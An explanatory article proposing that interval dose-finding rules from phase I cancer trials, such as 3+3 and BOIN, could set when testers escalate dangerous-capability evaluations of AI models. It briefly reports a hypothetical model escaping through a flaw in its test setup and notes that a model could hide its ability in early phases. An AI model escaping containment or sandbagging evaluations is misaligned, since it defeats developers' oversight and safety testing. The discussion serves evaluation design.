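# Interval dose-finding rules as a template for staged dangerous-capability testing of AI models

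## Dose-finding trials and graded dangerous-capability tests

A phase I cancer trial tests a new drug in people for the first time. Investigators start at a low dose and move up in steps, deciding at each step whether the next patients get more, the same or less. In most trials, they follow a rule written in advance, based on how many patients at the current dose have had severe side effects. Statisticians call the rule an interval design if the decision depends on which interval the rate of these side effects falls in, or probably falls in.

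AI developers seem to face a similar decision when they test a powerful model before release. They check whether it can do things that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The tests range from cheap question sets to long exercises in realistic settings, and the later ones cost more and carry risks of their own. Developers might be able to use a preset rule, like those in dose-finding trials, to decide when to move from one test to the next, but this is a proposal and not an established practice.

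### What a phase I trial looks for

Patients in dose-finding cancer trials usually have advanced disease and have run out of standard treatments. Investigators want a dose low enough to be safe for most of them but high enough to be effective, since higher doses of classical chemotherapy tend to work better against the tumour. Hather and Mackey (2008) state in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* that finding this dose often requires giving some patients unsafe amounts of the drug.

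Dose-finding trials track dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), side effects defined before the trial as severe enough to count against a dose. Each protocol has its own list. In *A Phase I study of pazopanib in combination with gemcitabine*, a trial in patients with solid tumours, the list included a platelet count below 25,000, fever with a very low white-cell count, and a treatment delay of more than three weeks. Only events in the first treatment cycle counted. Hather and Mackey explain that, by convention, a listed event is a DLT unless the investigators can rule out the drug as its cause.

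The target toxicity rate, φ, is the share of patients with a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) that investigators accept at the dose they seek. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* puts it at around 20–33% in most trials. The acceptable rate depends on what other treatments the patients have. *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* (Yuan, Hess and colleagues, 2016) suggests that a rate above 30% may be acceptable where no effective treatment exists, and that 15% or 20% may suit other groups.

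The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose whose DLT probability is closest to φ, though the term is sometimes used more loosely. *AplusB* gives both this statistical definition and the US National Cancer Institute's, which is the highest dose without unacceptable side effects and sets no numerical threshold. *Study protocol of HGCSG1404 SNOW study*, which describes a gastric cancer trial, uses MTD for the dose that proves too toxic and recommends the dose below it. A cohort is a small group of patients, most often three, who receive the same dose before the next decision.

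Oncologists have begun to question whether trials should look for the maximum tolerated dose. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *TrialDesignBench* that recent shifts, above all the US drug regulator's Project Optimus, an initiative on cancer-drug dosing, have made many earlier designs obsolete. Hather and Mackey already doubted in 2008 that "more is better" would hold for newer targeted drugs. But AI testers would borrow the decision rule, and a rule for staying near a chosen event rate can be useful even when the highest tolerable dose is not the best one.

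### The 3+3 rule

The simplest such rule is the 3+3 design. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces it to a book chapter that came out of a clinical pharmacology course in Brussels in May 1972. It has stayed in use even though better statistical methods have existed for decades. Yuan and colleagues found that 32 of 34 phase I trials published in *Clinical Cancer Research* in 2015 used 3+3 or a close variant. They attribute this to the design's simplicity and transparency, since a physician can read the whole rule beforehand and judge whether it makes clinical sense.

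Three patients receive the lowest dose. What happens next depends on the count of DLTs at that dose.

| DLTs at the current dose | Next step |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Treat the next three patients one dose higher |
| 1 of 3 | Treat three more patients at the same dose |
| 2 or 3 of 3 | Treat the dose as unsafe and go down one |
| 1 of 6 | Treat the next three patients one dose higher |
| 2 or more of 6 | Treat the dose as unsafe and go down one |

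Suppose a trial has five planned doses and has reached the second. One of the first three patients has a DLT, so three more receive the same dose. If all three come through without a DLT, the count is 1 of 6 and the next patients get dose three. If one of them has a DLT, the count is 2 of 6, and no later patient receives dose two. In the version that Hather and Mackey describe, the trial ends once one dose has shown at most one DLT in six patients and the dose above it has shown two or more. The lower of the two becomes the MTD. (Some versions simply stop at the first unsafe dose.)

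Nowhere in this does a target rate appear. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes the point that 3+3 behaves like a design without stating what statistical question it answers. Its behaviour is still easy to work out. If each patient has a DLT with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of moving up from a dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a DLT. The second is the chance that one of them does and none of the next three do. The chance of moving up is 91% at p = 0.1, 49% at p = 0.3 and 17% at p = 0.5, so a dose that gives 30% of patients a severe side effect passes about half the time. Hather and Mackey argue that the DLT rate the rule settles on depends on how toxicity rises with dose for the particular drug, which nobody knows in advance. The estimates they collect lie between 19% and 29%. They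 are replying to clinicians, who tend to believe that the rule finds the dose at which 17% to 33% of patients have a DLT.

Six patients are also too few to estimate the DLT rate precisely. One DLT in six is an observed rate of 16.7%, but Yuan and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 64.1%.

An interval design keeps the simplicity of the 3+3 design and adds the target it lacks. The investigators first choose a target toxicity rate (φ), then derive two boundaries from it. They raise the dose if the observed rate is at or below the escalation boundary (λe), lower it if the rate is at or above the de-escalation boundary (λd), and otherwise give the next cohort the same dose. For a target of 30%, the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which Yuan and colleagues recommend, sets the boundaries at 23.6% and 35.8%. With a first cohort of three, these boundaries lead to the same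 decisions as 3+3.

Rules of this kind lean on four working assumptions:

- Toxicity rises with dose.
- Patients respond independently, so one patient's DLT does not change another's chances.
- Investigators know the outcomes at the current dose before they choose the next one.
- The drug stays the same from the first patient to the last.

Hather and Mackey consider the first assumption "usually quite reasonable". The formula above relies on the second, because it multiplies the patients' probabilities together. The third is less reliable, even in oncology, because doctors sometimes recognise an outcome as a DLT only after several patients have had it, and by then others may be on a higher dose.

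### What AI developers test for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Testers cannot stage the harm itself, so they use stand-ins. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes these as proxy tasks, chosen to give strong evidence of how close a model is to a capability threshold, a level of ability that enables severe harm.

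*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. The most common threats in it are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some developers also test for autonomy, such as whether a model could copy itself across servers and earn money to keep itself running. A few look at persuasion, or at whether a model deceives its developers about its aims.

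*Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how the tests fit together. The cheapest tests are question sets that a computer can score, such as multiple-choice questions on virology or chemistry. Testers often use them only to check whether a new model scores below an older one that they have already judged safe. In the next set of tests, the model works as an agent, with tools and the freedom to take many steps. It may have to break into a practice system or carry out a piece of machine-learning research. These tasks test particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, meaning that most would-be attackers fail for lack of them.

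In human-uplift studies, novices attempt laboratory work that resembles a step towards a weapon. Some work with the model's help and others with ordinary online resources, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. Tests at the far end of the range use realistic environments, in which a model might have to find an unknown flaw in test software and complete an attack without guidance.

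Each step in such a series is a test level, which can be ranked by difficulty or by hazard. The two rankings can differ, since an easy errand on the live internet might do more harm than a hard written exam in virology. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of such testing that assumes all tests lie on one scale of severity. The paper finds tentative support for this assumption because evaluators expect more severe capabilities to be harder for a model to achieve. In practice, testing is less orderly than a series of increasing doses. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence from comparison with older models through bottleneck tests to simulated threats, but adds that developers often run the different types in parallel or go back and forth between them.

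A score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's full ability. This effort, called elicitation, includes better prompts, tools, extra training (fine-tuning) and repeated tries. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal can look like inability, and an attacker may later find a way round it. Testers therefore often use a version of the model with most of the refusals removed. Even so, OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Forum suggests giving results a limited period of validity, since outsiders keep finding better techniques after release. Phase I trials have no close counterpart to this problem, because the dose is the number of milligrams the patient received, which doesn't depend on the doctor's effort.

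### Why moving up is a decision at all

Developers do not run all the later tests on every model because the tests use time and resources and can cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with older models take days, and that bottleneck tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. Simulated threat scenarios, including uplift studies, use so many resources that they may not be feasible for every model.

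The tests can also do damage. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) covers the testing of AI systems that control machines, from fixed benchmarks through simulation to real hardware and supervised field trials. Each stage needs different containment. Connecting real devices makes physical damage possible, and a field trial could directly harm people. For language models, the concern is older and more speculative. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Protecting against sudden capability jumps during training*, describes a hypothetical model that becomes vastly better at hacking midway through training. The developer runs its usual tests, some of which let the model run code, and the model escapes through a flaw in the test setup before anyone has looked at the scores. The post proposes "phased testing", which starts with tests that give the model almost no way to affect the world and gradually widens them. This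 argument is closer to the reasoning behind dose escalation than any other argument for ordering AI tests. The post concedes that phased testing fails against a model that hides its ability in the early phases.

When a drug trial stops early, the patients stay on a lower dose that they tolerate, but AI testers who stop early may miss a dangerous ability that the model has. The Forum says that developers may prefer to test too many models in depth, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

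A rule based on the medical pattern would set, before testing starts, the event rate at which testers move to the next level, the rate at which they go back, and the range in between, where they stay and collect more runs. The event could be an unplanned harmful action by the model or a dangerous task that it completes, and the choice matters a lot. Setting these criteria early prevents anyone from changing them once the results are in. The Forum reports that some developers already write down their methods and scoring in advance for that reason. But it also notes, as a counterargument, that testers often discover an evaluation's flaws only while running it.

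### Rules that already come close

A search of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no paper or company policy that applies 3+3, BOIN or any other dose-finding rule to staging AI tests, though it did find several rules with some of the same components.

Magic, a company that builds coding models, has the most explicit trigger among the policies METR compares. Once a model exceeds 50% accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the company must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, lists several inexpensive benchmarks and leaves the limits blank for each developer to set. Reaching any one limit triggers more intensive tests. These limits partly resemble interval dose-finding rules because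 they are preset rates that determine when to test more intensively. However, a high score triggers the next stage, whereas a drug trial moves to the next level when the event rate is low. There is also no second boundary that would send testers back to an earlier stage.

Other fixed limits govern release or shutdown. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's policy as accepting a model for deployment if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The illustrative defaults in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems, require stopping until a review after a single completed harm event in a high-consequence area, regardless of the event rate.

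AI governance has borrowed other ideas from medicine. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that a regulator should approve advanced models under a system like drug licensing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) draws on the history of drug trials to argue that an evaluation needs enough runs to support the claim based on it, and gives a formula for the number of runs. Neither paper gives a rule for choosing the next test. For AI used in hospitals, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* discusses a four-phase scheme by You and colleagues, modelled on clinical trials, and objects that the scheme does not specify which causal quantities should determine when to move from one phase to the next.

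Some software testing uses two boundaries with a waiting zone between them. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the classical sequential probability ratio test to check whether an AI agent has become worse after a change. After each run, the tester updates a measure of the evidence, then declares a pass, declares a fail or runs the agent again. Telling a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 52 runs on average if the agent has not become worse and about 34 if it has. Running the agent again resembles staying at the same dose, but a pass does not move testing to a higher level.

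The most similar schemes manage AI agents at work. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) lets an agent earn independence one skill at a time. The agent moves up a tier when the share of its outputs that a person had to correct is low enough and has fallen over recent windows, and a human approves. It drops back automatically if the correction rate passes a second limit. *HAIF* (2026) similarly requires at least three, five and eight work cycles before successive promotions, and demotes an agent immediately after a critical error. In both schemes, a low rate of bad events opens the next level, as in a drug trial. But the next level gives the agent freedom to work with less supervision, and neither scheme is designed for hazardous tests. Weber and Taneja's small pilot measured output quality and how well it recovered when the topic changed, but did not test the promotion rule.

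## How the escalation and de-escalation boundaries are set

The accuracy limit that triggers more testing at Magic was set directly, as were the correction rates that move an agent up or down in Weber and Taneja's scheme. In BOIN, investigators choose the target toxicity rate, φ, and two further rates that they would regard as clearly too low and clearly too high. The boundaries are then calculated from these rates to make wrong dosing decisions as rare as possible.

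### What counts as a wrong decision

Liu and Yuan (2013), in *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials*, treat a trial as a series of decisions about the next cohort. If investigators knew the true DLT rate at the current dose, they would raise the dose if the rate was below φ, lower it if the rate was above φ, and otherwise keep it the same. Yuan and colleagues call this hypothetical trial the "oracle" design.

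In practice, investigators see only a few patients, so the DLT rate they observe can be misleading. If 40% of patients would have a DLT at a given dose, there is still a 34% chance that at most one of the first five will, which would make the dose look much safer than it is.

To simplify the problem, Liu and Yuan consider only three possible values for the true rate. The first is the target, φ. The second, φ1, is the highest rate that investigators would still call too low, and the third, φ2, is the lowest rate that they would call too toxic. The default values are φ1 = 0.6φ and φ2 = 1.4φ, so for a 30% target, φ1 is 18% and φ2 is 42%.

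| True DLT rate at the current dose | Right decision | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 = 18% | Go up | Stay or go down |
| φ = 30% | Stay | Go up or go down |
| φ2 = 42% | Go down | Stay or go up |

Liu and Yuan compare choosing these three rates to planning the size of a trial, where statisticians first name the smallest difference worth detecting. The true rate is not expected to equal any of the three exactly. A dose with a true rate of 28% is close enough to the target that a wrong move does little harm, and a dose with a rate of 70% is easy to recognise as too high. Doses with rates between these are harder to judge, and mistakes about them matter more than at 28%.

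Investigators can adjust φ1 and φ2. Liu and Yuan consider it reasonable to set φ1 at 50–70% of the target φ and φ2 at 130–150%. The data could not reliably distinguish values much closer to φ from φ itself. In *BOIN*, a paper on the design's software, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that with 15 patients at each of two doses, a standard test at the 10% significance level has only a 7% chance of distinguishing a DLT rate of 25% from one of 35%.

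The last ingredient is a prior probability for each of the three rates, meaning how likely it is before any patient receives the dose. BOIN normally gives each a probability of one third. The chance of a wrong decision is then

⅓ × P(not staying, if the rate is φ) + ⅓ × P(not going up, if the rate is φ1) + ⅓ × P(not going down, if the rate is φ2)

and the best boundaries are those that make this sum as small as possible.

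### From three rates to two boundaries

The whole calculation for three patients is simple enough to do by hand. There are four possible results, and each is more likely under some of the rates than under others.

| DLTs in 3 patients | Chance if the rate is 18% | Chance if 30% | Chance if 42% | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.1% | 34.3% | 19.5% | Go up |
| 1 | 36.3% | 44.1% | 42.4% | Stay |
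| 2 | 8.0% | 18.9% | 30.7% | Go down |
| 3 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 7.4% | Go down |

Because the three rates start out equally probable, the decision that matches the largest number in a result's row is wrong least often. The decision is close for one DLT in three, which is nearly as likely at a rate of 42% as at 30%.

The general formula comes from the same comparison. If the true rate is p, the chance of m DLTs in n patients is proportional to p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m). Going up is at least as good as staying when the data are at least as likely under φ1 as under φ:

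φ1^m × (1 − φ1)^(n − m) ≥ φ^m × (1 − φ)^(n − m)

Taking logarithms and gathering the terms in m gives

m × log[φ(1 − φ1) / (φ1(1 − φ))] ≤ n × log[(1 − φ1) / (1 − φ)]

Dividing by n and by the logarithm on the left leaves the observed rate, m/n, on one side. Investigators should go up if it is at or below

λe = log[(1 − φ1) / (1 − φ)] / log[φ(1 − φ1) / (φ1(1 − φ))]

The same steps with φ2 in place of φ1 give the de-escalation boundary:

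λd = log[(1 − φ) / (1 − φ2)] / log[φ2(1 − φ) / (φ(1 − φ2))]

Comparing φ1 with φ2 directly is unnecessary. Duan, Yuan and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Decision Framework for Phase I Dose-Finding Designs* that the likelihood peaks at the observed rate and falls on both sides. If φ1 fits the data at least as well as φ, it must therefore fit better than φ2, which is further from the observed rate than φ is.

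For a target of 30%, the numbers are

λe = log(0.82 / 0.70) / log(0.246 / 0.126) = 0.158 / 0.669 = 0.236

λd = log(0.70 / 0.58) / log(0.294 / 0.174) = 0.188 / 0.525 = 0.358

(Some tables print 0.359, because the unrounded value is 0.3585.) Each boundary lies between the target and the rate on that side, at the point where the two explain the data equally well. Yuan and colleagues list the values for other targets:

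| Target rate φ | Escalation boundary λe | De-escalation boundary λd |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 15% | 0.118 | 0.179 |
| 20% | 0.157 | 0.238 |
| 25% | 0.197 | 0.298 |
| 30% | 0.236 | 0.358 |
| 35% | 0.276 | 0.419 |
| 40% | 0.316 | 0.479 |

During the trial, nobody needs the formulas. The investigators can turn the boundaries into counts beforehand and print them in the protocol. For a 30% target:

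| Patients at the current dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go up if DLTs are at most | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Go down if DLTs are at least | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

After six patients, investigators using BOIN escalate with zero or one DLT, stay at the same dose with two, and de-escalate with three or more. The 3+3 design, by contrast, treats two DLTs in six patients as too many. BOIN also includes rules for four, five or seven patients, which 3+3 lacks. *Advancing Model-Assisted Design in Phase I Trials through Bayesian Dose-Response Model* (Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando, 2025) extends the counts to 36 patients, at which point investigators escalate with eight or fewer DLTs and de-escalate with 13 or more.

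### Why the same boundaries serve throughout

The number of patients cancels out of the formulas because it multiplies both sides of the inequality. Ten times as many patients with the same DLT rate would strengthen the evidence without changing which of two rates it favours. The formulas are also the same at every dose, because each decision uses only the results at the current dose and every dose starts with the same three prior probabilities.

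Both conveniences depend on those priors being equal. R-universe's *BOIN*, a guide to trial software, gives the general formulas. The numerator of λe has an extra term, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the prior for φ1 to the prior for φ, divided by n. The formula for λd has a similar term. Suppose the investigators think that a dose is probably too low, and give φ1 a prior of one half and the other two rates a quarter each. With three patients at a 30% target, λe rises from 0.236 to 0.58, while λd stays at 0.358. The boundaries have now crossed, so at an observed rate of 50% the rule would call for both escalation and de-escalation. With 30 patients, λe is 0.27, which is below λd again.

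Liu and Yuan tried priors that made overdosing more probable at each higher dose, but these brought no improvement. They suspect that the rule already contains this information, since investigators only raise the dose because they expect the next one to be more toxic.

The crossing problem came to light when BOIN's developers asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2020 to recognise the design. In the agency's *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, Gao, Fernandes and Klein found several faults in the published derivation, and they sent the developers three rounds of comments. One fault was in the original rule, which lowered the dose when the observed rate was exactly λd. The reviewers showed that the claimed boundary did not always minimise the error. The corrected rule lowers the dose only if the rate is above λd. With a 30% target this changes no decision, because no realistic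 number of patients gives exactly that rate.

The reviewers also noted that a range of values can be equally good for a boundary. For three patients and a 30% target, any λe from zero to just under one third leads to the same decisions. They recommended the corrected design, but only with equal priors. The developers' *Erratum to: Bayesian optimal interval designs for phase I clinical trials* (2022) likewise requires equal priors for the theorem that the boundaries mark the points where one rate becomes more probable than another.

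The design is "optimal" only in a narrow sense. At each step, the calculation minimises the chance of a wrong decision about the next cohort. It treats the number of patients so far as fixed, although that number depends on how the trial has gone. Duan and colleagues call such reasoning "myopic" because it ignores what investigators might learn from the current dose that would help with later decisions.

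Even the best boundaries cannot make up for a lack of data. For a 30% target, the error formula gives a 54% chance of a wrong decision with three patients and 49% with six, compared with 67% for choosing among the three decisions at random. Some of these errors are mild, such as staying at a dose when it would have been better to go up. With 100 patients at one dose, the error would fall to about 12%. No phase I trial treats nearly that many, but AI testers could often run a test a hundred times, and they would get the same reduction in error if the runs were independent.

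### Adjusting the boundaries

Investigators who want more caution can lower φ2. Yuan and colleagues give boundaries for φ2 = 1.2φ, which lowers λd from 0.358 to 0.330 when the target is 30%. One DLT in three patients is an observed rate of 0.333, so with the lower boundary that result leads to a lower dose instead of the same dose. Yuan and colleagues warn that a stricter boundary protects patients but makes the trial somewhat less accurate, because locating the MTD takes data from doses on both sides of it.

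The target can also be chosen to make the de-escalation boundary match a limit that somebody else has set. Yan and colleagues imagine a regulator who insists on a lower dose whenever more than 25% of patients have had a DLT. A target of 21% puts λd at 0.250, which meets that requirement. This approach would suit an AI developer whose policy already names a rate that must always trigger a response.

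Liu and Yuan developed a second version of BOIN that replaces the three rates with three ranges, which together cover 0 to 100%. Its boundaries are further apart and change with the number of patients. Liu and Yuan prefer the three-rate version, which is simpler, did better in their simulations, and is what people normally mean by BOIN.

### Coherence and consistency

Statisticians use two properties to judge whether a dose-finding rule behaves sensibly. The first is coherence, which applies to single decisions. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* (Wheeler, 2016) defines a rule as coherent if it does not raise the dose for the next patient after a DLT or lower it after a patient has none.

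BOIN satisfies a different version, which Liu and Yuan call long-memory coherence. Investigators never raise the dose while the observed toxicity rate among all patients at the current dose is above φ, and never lower it while that rate is below φ. This holds because λe is always smaller than φ and λd is always larger.

But BOIN can break Wheeler's version, and four patients are enough to show it. Take a 30% target and cohorts of one:

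1. The first patient gets dose 1 and has no DLT, so the dose goes up.
2. The second patient gets dose 2 and has a DLT, so it goes down.
3. The third patient gets dose 1 and has no DLT, so it goes up again.
4. The fourth patient gets dose 2 and has no DLT, but the count there is now one in two, or 50%, and the dose goes down.

In the example, the fifth patient gets a lower dose right after the fourth tolerated a higher one. *Coherence principles in interval-based dose finding* (2020) criticises interval designs for this behaviour with cohorts of one and argues that they need extra rules to prevent it. Liu and Yuan reply that clinicians would rather judge a dose by everyone who has received it than by the last two or three patients. Their argument seems right here to methodologists who trust pooled data, since half of the patients at dose 2 had a severe side effect. It is harder to defend to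 a patient when a long good record at a dose leads investigators to escalate immediately after a dose-limiting toxicity. Duan and colleagues forbid such escalation in their simulations.

The second property, consistency, concerns the long run. Yuan and colleagues state that BOIN is guaranteed to find the true MTD when the sample is large. The theorem in Liu and Yuan is more careful, and what happens depends on how many doses have a true DLT rate between λe and λd:

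- If exactly one dose does, the trial eventually settles on it.
- If several do, the trial settles on one of them, which need not be the closest to φ.
- If none does, and the target lies within the range of the doses, the trial goes back and forth forever between the dose just below the interval and the dose just above it.

For a 30% target, the endless switching would occur between doses with true toxicity rates of 20% and 40%. The final dose is chosen in a separate step, so that choice may still be sound, but half the patients would keep receiving a dose that is too toxic. AI testers would probably face this problem often, because they have only a few test levels and the gaps between them can be large.

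### A trial with thirty patients

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the rule with a hypothetical trial that has five doses, 30 patients and a 30% target. To save time, the trial starts with one patient per dose and switches to cohorts of three after the first DLT.

Patients 1 and 2 tolerate doses 1 and 2. Patient 3 has a DLT at dose 3. According to the table, one DLT in one patient would mean lowering the dose, but the plan is to complete the cohort first. Patients 4 and 5 have no DLT, so the count is one in three and the dose stays the same. Patients 6 and 7 also have no DLT, and patient 8 is not evaluable. The count is now one in five, which the 3+3 design does not handle easily. Under BOIN, the next cohort gets dose 4 because the DLT rate of 20% is below λe.

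Two of the three patients at dose 4 have DLTs. A 3+3 trial would stop here, after 11 patients, and name dose 3 as the MTD. In the BOIN trial, three more patients get dose 3, all without a DLT. That dose now has one DLT in eight evaluable patients, so the investigators try dose 4 again. None of the three new patients has a DLT, which brings the total at dose 4 to two in six. The observed rate of 33% lies between the boundaries, and all the remaining patients get dose 4.

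| | BOIN | 3+3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dose chosen | 4 | 3 |
| DLTs among evaluable patients at that dose | 5 of 17 | 1 of 5 |
| Observed rate | 29.4% | 20% |
| 95% confidence interval | 10% to 56% | 0.5% to 72% |

The trial shows well how BOIN recovers from an unlucky cohort, but it is weak evidence that BOIN is better than 3+3. BOIN's developers made up the data, which have no underlying true DLT rate, so neither design's answer is right or wrong. The BOIN trial also used almost three times as many patients. In practice, investigators often treat an extra group at the dose that 3+3 selects, which narrows the gap. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that 3+3 has no rule for changing the dose if the extra group does badly.

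### The other interval designs

The cumulative cohort design is older than BOIN and is its closest relative. Investigators compare the observed rate with φ − Δ and φ + Δ, where Δ is a fixed margin. *On the Interval-Based Dose-Finding Designs* (Ji and Yang, 2017) lists the recommended margins: 0.09 for targets from 10% to 25%, 0.10 for 30% and 35%, 0.12 for 40%, and 0.13 for 45% and 50%. The designers found these margins by numerical search.

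With a 30% target, the older cumulative cohort design sets its boundaries at 0.20 and 0.40. Up to seven patients, it makes the same decisions as BOIN. With eight patients and three DLTs, the observed rate is 37.5%, and BOIN lowers the dose while the cumulative cohort design keeps it. Liu and Yuan argue that the wider interval can leave a trial stuck at the wrong dose. Duan and colleagues prove that the two designs are the same rule with different values of φ1 and φ2. The BOIN formulas give boundaries of 0.20 and 0.40 when φ1 is about 12% and φ2 is about 51%, values that suit investigators who worry only about large departures from the target.

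*A modified toxicity probability interval method for dose-finding trials* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2010) describes the modified toxicity probability interval (mTPI) design. Investigators choose a band of acceptable toxicity rates around the target, such as 25% to 35%. After each cohort, they calculate the posterior probability (the probability given the results so far) that the true rate lies below, inside or above the band, and divide each probability by the width of its interval. They raise the dose if the interval below the band has the largest quotient, keep it the same if the band itself does, and lower it if the interval above does.

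Yuan and colleagues object to the division. In their example, the target is 20% and the acceptable band runs from 17% to 23%.

| True DLT rate | Posterior probability | Width | Probability divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low (0 to 0.17) | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Acceptable (0.17 to 0.23) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| Too high (0.23 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.17 |

In a hypothetical example, the rule keeps giving patients a dose that has a 90% chance of being too toxic. It does so because it compares each interval's posterior probability divided by its width, and this quotient is 1.50 for the acceptable band and 1.17 for the region above it. Ordinary results can lead to the same conflict. Ji and Yang, who defend the mTPI family, report that the rule stays at the current dose after three dose-limiting toxicities in six patients when the target toxicity rate is 30%. With an acceptable band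 from 25% to 35%, the posterior probability that the dose is too toxic is then 80%, but the quotients are 1.29 for the band and 1.23 for the region above it.

Ji and Yang explain this as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The method treats the three intervals as competing models and penalises the wide ones. They add that the rule does lower the dose after four DLTs in eight patients or five in ten, when the observed rate is the same but based on more patients.

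In the framework of Duan and colleagues, dividing by width is equivalent to giving each of the three intervals a prior probability of one third, however narrow it is. In the example above, the band from 17% to 23% would then start with as much probability as everything from 23% to 100%. Under that prior, the dose has a 43% chance of being too toxic and a 55% chance of being in the acceptable band, so staying is more likely to be the right choice. The 90% figure instead assumes that all rates between 0 and 100% are equally likely at the start. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is over which prior is reasonable. It is hard to see why a band should gain probability because investigators drew it narrowly, though BOIN's own prior, which puts all the probability on three exact rates, is no more realistic.

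The theoretical defence matters little for patients, and Ji and Yang accept that safety boards would be troubled by a rule that keeps the same dose after three DLTs in six patients. A revised version, mTPI-2, divides the regions above and below the acceptable band into pieces as wide as the band. Investigators find the piece with the largest quotient, then lower the dose if it lies above the band and raise the dose if it lies below. After three DLTs in six patients, the quotient is still 1.29 for the band from 25% to 35% but 2.17 for the piece from 45% to 55%, so the dose goes down. (Ji and Yang print "stay" for this case, which contradicts their rule.) The keyboard design is equivalent to mTPI-2. Its developers call the pieces "keys", and Gao and colleagues describe the decision as depending on where the strongest key lies relative to the target key.

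The table compares the four rules at a 30% target, with a band from 25% to 35% for the last two.

| DLTs at the current dose | BOIN | Cumulative cohort | mTPI | mTPI-2 or keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 2 of 6 | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 3 of 6 | Go down | Go down | Stay | Go down |
| 3 of 8 | Go down | Stay | Stay | Go down |
| 2 of 9 | Go up | Stay | Stay | Go up |

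The i3+3 design, which Duan and colleagues describe as a smarter version of 3+3, resembles the interval designs. It keeps the simple up-or-down form, and investigators can print its decision table in advance. It uses a fixed rule, without a probability model, to allow for how much the observed rate varies when few patients have received a dose. Researchers continue to develop new interval designs. For example, *Posterior Predictive Design for Phase I Clinical Trials* (Fu, Zhou and Lee, 2025) presents one based on predictive hypothesis testing.

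Liu and Yuan explain that these rules agree so often because a few patients at a dose can produce only a few different counts, and most of those counts clearly favor one decision. The designs also perform similarly in simulations. An AI developer who borrowed one of them would therefore gain little from a long search for the best one, and should spend the effort on choosing the target rate and the width of the acceptable band. Switching between BOIN, the cumulative cohort design, mTPI and mTPI-2 would not help with dependent test runs either. Duan and colleagues show that all four use the same binomial likelihood, which treats each patient as independent evidence.

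## Dropping a dose, choosing the final dose, and how well the rules perform

BOIN's boundaries determine only which dose the next cohort receives. BOIN has a separate rule for deciding when a dose is too dangerous to try again, and another for choosing which dose to recommend when the trial ends.

### Abandoning a dose

When investigators lower the dose, they can return to the higher one later, as they did with dose 4 in the thirty-patient example, but dropping a dose rules it out for the rest of the trial. Under Yan and colleagues' rule, investigators drop a dose if at least three patients have received it and the posterior probability that its DLT rate exceeds φ is above 0.95. They also drop every higher dose. If they drop the lowest dose, they stop the trial and recommend no dose.

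The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the first patient. After m DLTs in n patients, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters m + 1 and n − m + 1. For three DLTs in three patients and a 30% target, this gives

P(rate > 0.30) = 1 − 0.30⁴ = 0.992

and for two DLTs in three patients

P(rate > 0.30) = 1 − (4 × 0.30³ − 3 × 0.30⁴) = 0.916

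So investigators drop the dose after three DLTs in three patients. After two, they go down a level but may return. The same calculation for larger groups gives these limits:

| Patients at the dose | Go down if DLTs are at least | Drop the dose if DLTs are at least | Probability that the rate exceeds 30% at the drop limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.992 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.971 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 0.953 |
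| 12 | 5 | 7 | 0.982 |
| 15 | 6 | 8 | 0.974 |

The three-patient minimum makes a difference, because two DLTs in two patients would already give 0.973.

This rule is a backstop and reacts slowly. If half of all patients would have a DLT at some dose, the chance that the first three all do is only 12.5%. The rule can also remove a good dose. If the true DLT rate is exactly 30% and investigators give the dose to up to nine patients, checking after every three, they have about a 13% chance of dropping it. An AI tester who checked after every few runs of a long test would have many more chances to make this mistake.

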